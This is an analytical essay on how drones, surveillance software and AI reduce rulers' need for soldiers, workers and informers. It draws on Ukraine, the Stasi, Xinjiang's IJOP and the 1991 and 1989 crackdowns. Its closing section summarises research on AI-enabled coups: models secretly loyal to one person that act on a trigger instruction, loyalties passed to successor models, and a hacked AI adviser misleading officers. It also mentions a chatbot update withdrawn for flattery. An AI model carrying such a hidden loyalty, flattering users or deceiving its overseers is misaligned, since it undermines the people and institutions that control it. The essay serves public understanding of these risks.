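Ukraine still has a mass army, although it should be one of the first places to do without one if such armies were obsolete. NATO sources say drones now cause most battlefield wounds there, according to Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026). Ukraine has about a million people in its armed forces, or about 2.6 percent of its population of around 39 million. That participation rate is almost the same as revolutionary France's in 1794.

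Ukraine is still short of soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes front-line units at half strength. The deputy commander of a battalion near Pokrovsk said the area it covered had doubled while its numbers had fallen to about half of full strength. In March the defence minister said about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. The army also competes with the economy for men, and by January 2025 about 950,000 had deferments at the request of businesses.

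Drones replace some infantry. In early 2025 Ukrainian officers described using them to watch the trenches and attack Russian troops as they approached, so that the infantry fired only at those who got through. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Compensates Manpower Shortages With Drones* describes a battalion whose drones almost held its part of the line by themselves. Its use of small attack drones had risen from 15 on a good day to at least 60 on a normal one. But drones cannot fly in bad weather, and spring leaves hide soldiers from their cameras.

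Drones have also made the infantry's work harder. Radio Svoboda's *Обратная сторона "киллзоны". Поле боя к исходу четвертого года войны* describes a "kill zone" along the front, in places tens of kilometres deep, where drones attack almost anything that moves in the open. Ukraine has too few infantry for a continuous line and holds scattered positions instead. Pickup trucks drop soldiers up to 7 kilometres from these positions, and the soldiers carry their heavy equipment the rest of the way on foot. Russia sends single soldiers and small groups through the gaps, and Ukraine needs people on the ground to stop them.

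Because the journey is so dangerous, soldiers stay at their positions for months. The Kyiv Independent's *Behind Ukraine's manpower crisis lies a bleak new battlefield reality for infantry* (2025) describes Ruslan, a 54-year-old whose only combat mission lasted 146 days, nearly all of it in a cramped dugout under fire. Exhaustion and the lack of a clear end date drive recruits to desert, which leaves even fewer people to relieve those who remain.

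Robots on wheels or tracks now do much of the carrying. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the vast majority were simple supply runs. Robots still carry very few of the wounded. Soldiers quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) estimate that robots do at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations. After soldiers had scanned the route with a laser, the robot described in that article drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator steering it, so its operators could watch for mines and enemy drones.

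Russia relies on such robots too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, and that Russia has had to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs as a result. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff has counted fewer, 3,213 since 2022. Supply robots save drivers' lives, but like the railways, they also allow infantry to stay in places where food and ammunition would otherwise run out.

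A drone force can also run short of skilled people. Small attack drones need far fewer people each than Reapers do, but most can strike only once, so people have to keep preparing and flying new ones. The deputy commander near Pokrovsk complained that qualified specialists and soldiers "who know how to think" were hard to find. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that machines raise the value of human judgement.

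Drones may have reduced Ukraine's need for soldiers even though it is still short of them. Taras Chmut, a military analyst who runs a charity that supplies the army, blames the way the army manages its people more than their number. Another analyst, Pavlo Narozhnyi, thinks Ukraine has enough soldiers to hold its lines and launch small offensives, but not larger ones. By October 2026, Russia had taken about 380 square miles that year and Ukraine had retaken about 316, although Russia had far more people to draw on. Drones seem to have lowered the number of soldiers needed to defend a line more than the number needed to advance.

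Russia's losses also suggest that its army still needs people. A NATO official quoted by Lidovky.cz said that Russia had lost 455,000 soldiers since the start of 2026 but recruited only about 415,000.

### Votes and taxes in exchange for soldiers

Ukraine and Russia are both offering more to those who will fight. In June 2026 Ukraine introduced contracts with higher pay and fixed terms for infantry. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in 2022, and hundreds of thousands of men fled the country. Since then it has attracted volunteers with pay and benefits that are high by Russian standards. Over the past two centuries, states that needed soldiers have also offered political rights.

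The idea dates back to at least the fifth century BC, when the Greek text *The Constitution of the Athenians* argued that poor Athenians had power because they rowed the city's warships. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski generalized it, arguing that societies become more equal as a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. The historian Charles Tilly added that European rulers preparing for war needed taxes as well as men. People resisted handing over either, so rulers had to bargain with them, and representative assemblies and legal rights came partly out of that bargaining.

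The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni apply the idea to the conscript armies that replaced mercenaries from the late eighteenth century. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), they argue that elites provided more public goods and took less for themselves so that people would be willing to fight. Elites also tried to build a common national identity.

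Onorato and colleagues found that universal conscription became more common as railway networks grew, while conscription with exemptions for the rich did not. Universal conscription strengthened the case for making the rich pay more of the cost of war. Scheve and Stasavage had earlier linked the mass wars of the twentieth century to much steeper taxes on high incomes and inheritances. Supporters of these taxes spoke of conscripting wealth, arguing that if the state could draft the sons of poor families, it could also take money from rich ones.

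The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue instead that rulers extend the vote mainly because they fear revolution. If a crowd fills the capital, the government can promise higher spending on the poor, but it can break that promise once the crowd goes home. Giving people the vote is more convincing, because they can keep demanding the spending after the danger has passed. Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the vote in Britain in 1832, reportedly said that the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

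Industry also gave the rich less to fear from democracy. A new government can divide a large estate among the people who farm it, but it can't divide a car factory in the same way. Factory owners can limit how heavily voters tax them by threatening to invest abroad, and they benefit from schools that train their workers.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews the research on these theories and notes that most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. He doubts that fear of being overthrown was the main reason for democracy, because countries with many privately owned guns are no more likely to be democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test of this, though, since a general strike can frighten a government without anyone firing a shot.

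The statistics only partly fit the military theory. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war had participation rates about 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than those of other great powers, after adjustments, but did not have larger armies. Voters may be more willing to serve, or governments may give the vote to people they are about to call up. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

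Mass armies have also existed without democracy. Japan introduced universal conscription in 1873 and Russia in 1874, decades before most men in either country could vote. The Soviet Union had no free elections when it fought the Second World War with one of the largest armies in history. The Chinese communists offered their soldiers land reform. Rulers who need people to fight have to give them something or frighten them enough, but they don't have to give them political power.

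Democracy does not require a mass war either. Sweden agreed to universal suffrage at the end of 1918, though it had not fought a war since 1814. Revolutions in Russia and Germany had alarmed its elites, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory better than Andreski's. India fits neither theory very well. It adopted universal suffrage soon after independence, when it had a volunteer army and a mostly poor, rural population. The need for soldiers was therefore one of several reasons countries extended the vote, and it probably explains when European countries did so better than it explains democracy in general.

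### How automation could weaken the bargain

von Knebel argues that AI could remove several of these causes at once. A state with automated weapons needs fewer recruits, and owners of automated companies need fewer educated workers. Strikes and refusals to serve then lose much of their force, as in the earlier example of a general strike. AI could also help autocrats with a traditional weakness, which is processing information and making good decisions. And if most income came from owning machines, inequality could rise, and the rich would have more to fear from voters who wanted to share it out. Of all these changes, von Knebel considers the automation of ordinary work and the resulting inequality the most dangerous. Automated armies and cheaper repression contribute less in his account, though they could also protect a ruler from coups.

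Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because these systems need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people could lose influence without a coup or a machine turning against them, since each replacement might seem sensible to whoever makes it. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another. For example, a company with no employees could lobby for laws that make it easier for others to do without employees.

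The recent history of conscription counts against the military part of this argument. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither took votes away from the people it no longer called up, and the number of democracies in the world rose for most of the next three decades. If democracy had depended only on the need for soldiers, it should have visibly weakened by now as that need declined.

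But these countries still needed their people as workers and taxpayers. Full automation would remove that need too, so the past fifty years are only a partial test. Ukraine's shortage of infantry is only slightly reassuring for the same reason. A government might still need soldiers in the trenches while needing far fewer office workers, and, as Russia has found, it can pay people to fight without giving them a say in government.

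Rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites granted the franchise for this reason, because it would still bind them after the threat of unrest had passed. People who can vote can use the vote to protect it, and officials and judges get used to obeying elected governments. But this protection can fail. According to research that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies that start sliding towards autocracy avoid a complete breakdown. That figure covers only countries already in trouble, so we can infer little from it about how likely a stable democracy is to start sliding.

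Most people in democracies also still have the power to protect themselves, because they can vote and because employers and governments depend on their work. While that lasts, they could give every citizen a share in the income from AI, or require parliament's consent before a government buys automated police or weapons. Waiting would be risky, because a government that no longer needed its people could easily repeal an earlier government's promises. An ownership stake that citizens hold themselves would be harder to take back than a benefit the government pays each year.

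Governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and how this affects democracy seems to depend on whether democracy or oil came first. The Gulf monarchies have grown rich from oil without becoming democratic. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. It put much of the revenue into a public fund answerable to parliament. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show whether democratic institutions would survive if the government needed neither their work nor their taxes.

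## Watching a population: the labour of surveillance

A government that gives its people less has more reason to watch them, and watching has always taken a great deal of labour. People had to collect information, by opening letters or befriending a suspect, then read it and decide whether it mattered. Machines took over much of the collection decades ago. They are now taking over the reading and some of the decisions, work that used to limit how many people the police could follow closely.

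### The Stasi's staff and files

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was communist East Germany's secret police. It had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the German agency that looked after its records. That was one full-time employee for every 180 of the country's roughly 16.4 million people. The KGB had one for every 595 Soviet citizens in 1990, as Jedlitschka (2012) notes in *The Lives of Others*. About one East German in 100 was an informer, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008).

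The Stasi's methods were simple. The historian Gary Bruce, quoted by Common Dreams (2014), names mail, telephone and informants as the main ones. One file describes an attempt to recruit a high-school student. Even with reports from his principal and a club he belonged to, the Stasi knew less about him than many people now put on Facebook.

The surviving Stasi files take up 111 kilometres of shelves, and NZ Herald reports that they are indexed on 39 million cards. There is no reliable count of how much of this anyone read, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit. If every full-time employee had done nothing but read and listen for eight hours a day, the Stasi would have had less than three minutes a day for each East German. In practice, many employees guarded buildings, ran informers or did paperwork.

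The Stasi could tape a phone call with nobody present, but an officer then needed an hour to listen to an hour of talk. The officer also had to know who "Uncle Karl" was and whether a complaint about the price of coffee was political. More microphones would only have produced more tapes for the same listeners, so the Stasi had to choose whom to watch closely before it knew much about them.

### From data to detention in Xinjiang

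Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the government was holding up to a million of them in "political education" camps. Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the system, and a security company reverse-engineered it. The central system remains largely unknown, but the app shows how information about a person can lead to an arrest.

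The IJOP draws on data from many sources. Cameras, some of them with facial recognition, film the streets. Checkpoints record identity cards, and "wifi sniffers" pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. The system also receives records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcels. Officials visit homes and enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious practice.

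The system links all this to the person's national identity number. This creates a profile that an officer can look up by name or address, and a record of where the person's phone, identity card and car have been.

Next, the IJOP flags anything classed as abnormal. Much of this appears to rely on simple if-then rules. For example, if someone drives a car registered to another person, the system sends an officer to investigate. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including people who have returned from abroad, people who seldom use their front door, and people whose household uses too much electricity. It also classes 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

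The flag reaches a local officer's phone as an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or their relatives, may search their phone, and fills in a form that includes whether they seem suspicious. Officials then decide, without any court involved, whether to send the person to a camp, restrict their movements or leave them alone.

The IJOP's software was used to decide where to look, but people still supplied much of the data and did nearly all of the follow-up. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor families in Xinjiang, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up with the system. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe Chinese surveillance more generally as a merger of digital technology and grassroots organisations.

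The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) shows how fast this kind of surveillance could work. In one week in June 2017, the platform (IJOP) flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures, which are administrative areas below the province.

| What happened to them | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 |
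| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 |

The categories add up to about 400 fewer people than the total, but officials still locked up roughly two-thirds of those on the list. Some of the others had moved away, and some had died and other people were using their documents. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which obtained the bulletin, had experts authenticate it. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications and said that the camps were vocational training centres.

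Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed another leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture that gives the reasons for individual detentions. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of them, and did not accuse even these people of committing or planning violence. Four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative. One woman, "Ms. T", had received four phone calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

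An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that the authorities later set arrest quotas. To meet the quotas, officers picked up drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. So the software cannot have been the cause of all the detentions. It gave officials names, but their superiors wanted a large number of prisoners.

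### What language models add

The IJOP's known rules mostly deal with things a computer can count or match, such as kilowatt-hours and licence plates. But people reveal most about their opinions in ordinary language, and older software could do little with that except search for listed words. Chinese internet users got round such lists by calling 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, "May 35th". When censors add that phrase to a list, users can invent another. A language model can often work out a new euphemism from its context, and it can usually tell someone planning a protest from someone complaining about one.

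It can also do this cheaply. Suppose ten million people each send 50 short messages a day. At five seconds per message, reading them all would take about 87,000 people working eight-hour shifts, nearly as many as the Stasi's full-time staff. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 20 tokens per message, the day's messages come to 10 billion tokens. Some small models already cost ten cents per million tokens in 2025, so processing the messages would cost about $1,000 a day. Instructions and written answers might multiply that several times, and a better model would cost more, but a poor province could still afford it.

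Machine translation also removes the shortage of people who can read minority languages. Police watching Uyghurs or Tibetans need such readers, who may have friends or relatives among the suspects. A model has no such ties, but it makes more mistakes in languages with little written material to learn from. A state may therefore most often misunderstand the people it most wants to watch.

Governments could also use models to question people. A chatbot could telephone every household in a district, ask why someone was away on Tuesday, and compare the answer with what his brother said. It could also pose as a sympathetic friend in thousands of online groups, whereas the Stasi had to recruit informers to infiltrate groups. There is little public evidence of governments doing this on a large scale, but some officials are interested in related uses. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an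 account apparently linked to a Chinese government body. The user had wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose a country of ten million people contains 1,000 plotters. The police have a test that is 99 percent accurate both ways, so it flags 99 percent of plotters and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 of the plotters, which sounds excellent. But it also flags 1 percent of the 9,999,000 innocent people, or about 100,000 of them. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

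990 / (990 + 99,990) ≈ 1%

The test is good, but plotters are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent people means it flags far more of them than plotters. For half the flagged people to be plotters, the test would have to clear about 99.99 percent of innocent people.

For most of history this made mass screening nearly useless. If a detective needed ten working days to check each person, checking everyone on the list would take about 4,600 detectives a year, and the plotters could carry out their plan in the meantime. Police did better by starting from a tip or a known suspect, because plotters are much more common among a plotter's friends than in the general population.

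Follow-up that takes little human labour changes this. Suppose an AI agent can read each flagged person's messages and apply a second test, also 99 percent accurate, whose errors are independent of the first test's. A third test would work the same way.

| After | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two tests | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
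| Three tests | 970 | 10 | 99% |

The weak point is the assumption that the tests' mistakes are unrelated. If the first test flags a man because he shares a name with a suspect, a second test that uses the same mixed-up file will probably flag him too. Three copies of one model may all misread the same joke. Getting independent evidence often still requires sending someone to investigate in person. Police also have few real plotters to learn from, so nobody can be sure that a test for plotters is 99 percent accurate.

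A government can also get round the limit by ignoring mistakes. If it detained everyone the first test flagged, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 plotters and imprison about 1 percent of the population. Estimates of the share of Turkic Muslims detained in Xinjiang are higher than that. The China analyst Samantha Hoffman told ICIJ that errors can even help to frighten people, because nobody knows when they are safe. But errors also hurt the government, because people have less reason to obey if the obedient are as likely to disappear as rebels.

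The phone searches in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, show that errors can also come from how the authorities define a suspect. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that police searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times in nine months, looking for any of 50,000 files on a list of "violent and terrorist" material. Radio Free Asia's *Rights group says Xinjiang phone search program targets Uyghurs* reports that they found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation* reports that 57 percent of the matching files appeared to be common Islamic religious material. The software may have matched the files perfectly, and more accurate software would not help someone whose government treats a reading of the Quran as a sign of terrorism.

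### Immigration enforcement and policing in democracies

Democracies use similar tools, but people the police wrongly flag can usually go to court. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image of the thief. He was innocent, and he sued. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial-recognition result. They must therefore do more work on each match, which restores part of the old limit.

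US immigration enforcement has moved towards faster matching. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track their cases. ICE officers began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare people's faces with government databases. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told his staff that officers could treat a match as definitive even if the person produced a birth certificate. If so, the app's errors would be harder to correct than those in Detroit.

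The US State Department has used AI to judge what people write. In March 2025 officials described a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which searched foreign students' social media accounts so that the department could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. People can disagree about what counts as a false positive here, because the software has to distinguish support for a terrorist group from criticism of Israel. Non-citizens are easier to target than voters because the government can expel them without convicting them of a crime.

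Public anger can also limit surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, Congress restricted the collection of phone records. But courts and legislatures can respond only to surveillance they know about, and software that reads millions of messages is easier to hide than thousands of police officers opening letters.

### Effects on protest and public spending

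It is hard to measure whether this surveillance keeps rulers in power, because governments buy more of it where they expect unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less surveillance could make it look as if surveillance caused protests.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, got round this with the weather. They combined records of unrest in Chinese prefectures with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. ScienceBlog gives the size of the data set as 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts. When protests are breaking out around the country, a thunderstorm can affect whether one happens in a particular city, and the police cannot choose the weather. Beraja and colleagues used an algorithm to find which weather conditions went with unrest, then tested whether those conditions had less effect where the police had already bought more AI:

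Unrest = b₁·AI + b₂·weather + b₃·(weather × AI) + other factors + error

The model measures everything in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average). In the basic version, b₂ was 0.92 and b₃ was −0.23, so an extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. The effect fell by at least half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which fits the idea that reading the pictures was the bottleneck. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities buying modern technology.

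Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The software seems to have replaced patrols and complemented analysts.

These estimates have limits. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, and a contract does not prove that anyone used the software well. The basic estimate of b₃ falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, although versions with more controls meet it. Records of unrest depend on news reports, which China censors. Beraja and colleagues do not argue that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

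In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, Xu (2020) models a dictator who faces a few radicals, who might organise a protest, and many moderates, who might join it. If the police cannot tell them apart, the cheapest way to prevent a protest is often to keep the moderates content by spending on hospitals and welfare. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Spending on moderates to keep them from protesting is the same kind of bargain that rulers made to get soldiers, and better information similarly weakens a ruler's reason to offer it.

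Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that local governments completed at different times. The first phase built population databases, identity card tracking systems and internet monitoring tools. Xu compared changes in about 40 prefectures that had finished this phase by 2005 with changes in the rest, a method called difference-in-differences. Security spending rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the early group, depending on the statistical model, while welfare spending grew more slowly in that group.

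The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. These places had about 0.1 more political prisoners per year than the others, a large increase given an average of only 0.13. The number of hospital beds also grew by 2.4 percent less, though the number of schoolchildren did not change noticeably.

The comparison assumes that the early counties would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Their similar earlier trends support this, but the spending data end in 2007, two years after the first systems were complete. The count of known political prisoners is also incomplete. The gap in prisoners had closed by 2017, and Xu suggests this may be because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

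Together, the two studies suggest that digital surveillance helps an already strong state prevent protests and concede less. Both cover periods before capable language models existed, so they provide little evidence of how much low-cost automated reading adds.

### What rulers still cannot find out

If people learn to hide their opinions, surveillance may undermine itself. People who fear punishment pretend to support the government, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, so neither the ruler nor their neighbours know how many want it to fall. In a survey a few months after East Germany's revolution of 1989, about three-quarters of East Germans said it had completely surprised them. The Stasi had reported growing discontent, but no informer could know what people would do once they saw a hundred thousand others in the street, because the people themselves did not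 know.

Digital records are harder to fake than opinions. A man can praise the party to an official while his phone shows that he spends every evening with a banned preacher. Giving up a smartphone to avoid being tracked can also attract attention, since the IJOP's 36 types of people include former smartphone users. The safest response is to keep the phone and use it only for harmless things.

People who do not realise that software reads their messages have less reason to censor them, so secret surveillance should reveal more than an informer everyone suspects. Authoritarian governments largely conceal their digital control, and *Knowing Is Disturbing* (Guo and Kostka) uses a survey experiment and interviews to study how people react when they learn about it. Arrests can reveal the surveillance, and remote Tibetan communities that once welcomed mobile phones now have good reason to fear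 them. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 60 reported cases since 2021 of Tibetans arrested over their phone use, amid mass phone searches and compulsory apps with built-in surveillance.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2022 that AI could make this worse. A model trained on what frightened people write will indicate that they are satisfied, and the ruler will take its output as independent confirmation. Later events give their argument some support. The public version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, would not answer questions about the Tiananmen massacre. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because its responses were too flattering.

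None of this directly measures what rulers know, and a security ministry could use an uncensored model on private messages. On balance, AI probably helps rulers more to find people who fit a known pattern than to predict what a whole population would do in a crisis. A government can use AI to find and arrest organisers for years and still be surprised by a spontaneous revolt.

Officials hide things from their rulers too. The official who described the arrest quotas to Human Rights Watch said he and his colleagues later rarely marked anyone as suspicious. When the IJOP lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had just been working in the fields, wait for a yes, and record that everything was fine. The official attributed this to conscience or tiredness. The app already scores officials' work and logs their location when they submit a report, but it could not detect that the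 question was leading. A language model that listened to the conversation probably could, and one that questioned the villager directly would make the official unnecessary.

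## Orders that people can refuse: soldiers, police and coups

The officials in Xinjiang who stopped marking villagers as suspicious carried out an order badly rather than openly refusing it. Soldiers and police can do the same, and sometimes they refuse outright or join the other side. Political scientists call all of this defection, and rulers fear it because they cannot hold back a crowd by themselves.

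The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. A ruler can use some guards to frighten others, but at least some guards have to obey for a reason other than fear, such as pay, belief or the expectation that everyone else will obey.

### Why soldiers obey or refuse

Suppose a soldier receives an order to fire on a crowd. Let q be the soldier's estimate of the chance that the government will fall. P is the punishment for refusing if the government survives, T is the punishment for having fired if it falls, and M is the moral cost of shooting unarmed people. On average, refusing costs (1 − q)·P and obeying costs M + q·T, so the soldier does better by refusing when

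q > (P − M) / (P + T)

If P is 10, T is 6 and M is 2, the soldier refuses only if the government seems to have more than a 50 percent chance of falling. If the crowd includes the soldier's neighbours and M rises to 6, the threshold drops to 25 percent.

Real soldiers also act out of habit and loyalty to their comrades, but the formula explains two common observations. In slides for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), Sharon Nepstad concludes that soldiers from a subordinate ethnic group face high moral costs when ordered to repress their own people, and that troops rarely defect when foreign support makes the state look durable. Since q depends on what other soldiers do, a few refusals can set off many more.

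A soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd because neighbours are in it, or for fear of prison if the government falls. An autonomous weapon's software determines whether it fires, so neither reason applies to it.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials tried to seize power and stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, announced that he was ill and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building, and a few tank crews joined them.

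The plotters planned to storm the parliament early on 21 August, led by the KGB's elite Alpha unit. Alpha's officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing a great many people, and they refused. Several army generals also held back. The defence minister ordered the troops out of the city that morning, and the coup collapsed. Three young men had died in a clash with armoured vehicles.

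Much of this story comes from officers who had good reason to exaggerate their courage once Yeltsin had won. The plotters were indecisive, and a more determined group might have found others to carry out the attack. But even with thousands of soldiers already in Moscow, the plan depended on a few hundred specialists.

### Beijing, June 1989

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of student-led protests. Residents surrounded the first army convoys and argued with the soldiers, and the troops withdrew to the outskirts. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters and reportedly objected that he had no written order. A military court later sent him to prison.

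His army went without him, and on the night of 3 June it was among the units that shot their way towards Tiananmen Square. The troops killed at least several hundred people, and perhaps thousands. The 28th Army later stopped in front of an angry crowd and abandoned many of its vehicles, but by then other units held the square.

The government had brought in troops from several military regions, so it could do without those from any one region. Officers lowered M by keeping many soldiers away from the public and telling them that they were facing a counter-revolutionary riot. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, firmly backed the operation, so few soldiers had reason to think the government would fall. Xu commanded far more troops than the Alpha unit had, but he was easier to replace.

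### How much defections help protest movements

The best-known data on this question come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections only when the security forces' obedience broke down on a large scale. Such defections occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones.

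Chenoweth and Stephan's 2008 article reports that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Leaving partial successes aside, if a campaign without defections had a 20 percent chance of success (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying its odds by 46.5 would raise that chance to about 92 percent. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. E-International Relations' review of their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, gives a more modest figure, a 60 percent increase in the probability of success. The 2008 article found that defections had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns.

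The bigger problem is that soldiers may defect because a campaign is already winning. The data include defections up to the end of a campaign, when q may be close to 1 and changing sides is the safe choice. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality because it does not track the order of events. They also warn that the data may omit movements that were crushed as soon as they began, which would make protest look more successful than it is.

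Researchers also disagree about whether nonviolence causes defections. Stephan and Chenoweth expected it to, but found no significant effect. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, say that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to lead to defection, which they define to include quietly standing by. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence limited and mixed, partly because earlier measures combined different kinds of disloyalty.

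We therefore can't tell from the statistics alone how many governments would have survived if their troops had obeyed. The Moscow case is more convincing because we know the refusal came before the plotters gave up.

Governments can also organise their forces to make defection less likely. According to a study summarised in Peace Science Digest, rulers who create rival units to protect themselves from coups face more defections during uprisings, while those who create specialised units, such as riot police, face fewer. A fleet of armed drones would be an extreme kind of specialised unit.

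The prospect of defection also affects whether people protest. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* reports that between 1945 and 2013, nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin against governments with conscript armies. Conscripts resemble the people in the crowd, so activists expect them to refuse to shoot. A survey experiment during Algeria's 2019 uprising supported this explanation. If a government replaced conscripts with machines, many protests might never start, and counts of refusals and massacres would not include them.

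### How AI could make a coup easier

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine what happens if a ruler, general or company executive no longer needs people to obey. Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup if they could keep other forces from intervening. But someone had to persuade those battalions, and officers in stable democracies seldom agree to take part. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

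The most obvious way to get around people who might refuse orders is to build machines that are loyal to one person. A head of state could argue that military robots should obey their commander-in-chief, and a government at war could deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. A president who replaced civil servants with loyal AI agents could also enforce the law selectively against opponents and weaken elections without using the army.

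An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. An executive at an AI company might train a model to serve the company's customers normally until it received a certain instruction. If that model helped to build its successors, it could give them the same loyalty, and a later version could end up in military systems that had passed every test.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They could use it to hack into an army's robots, secretly build their own, or mislead the people still serving. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers all rely on one AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. Even if no soldiers had been replaced by machines, this would make every soldier think at once that the plotters were more likely to succeed.

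In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then. Some but not all of what they described now exists.

| Step | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace soldiers | Attack drones and supply robots | Robots that can seize and hold a city with few people to run them |
| Replace officials | Software that reads messages and selects suspects | Agents reliable enough to run whole departments |
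| Hide a loyalty | Test models that hide a goal until a signal appears | A loyalty that survives expert audits and passes from one model to the next |
| Gain exclusive access | Companies that use models months before releasing them | AI that surpasses the best experts in strategy, persuasion and weapons design |
| Hack an army's robots | Models that can find and exploit software flaws | Autonomous forces large enough to be worth taking over |
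| Build a secret army | Partly automated research and factories | Research and production that need almost no people |

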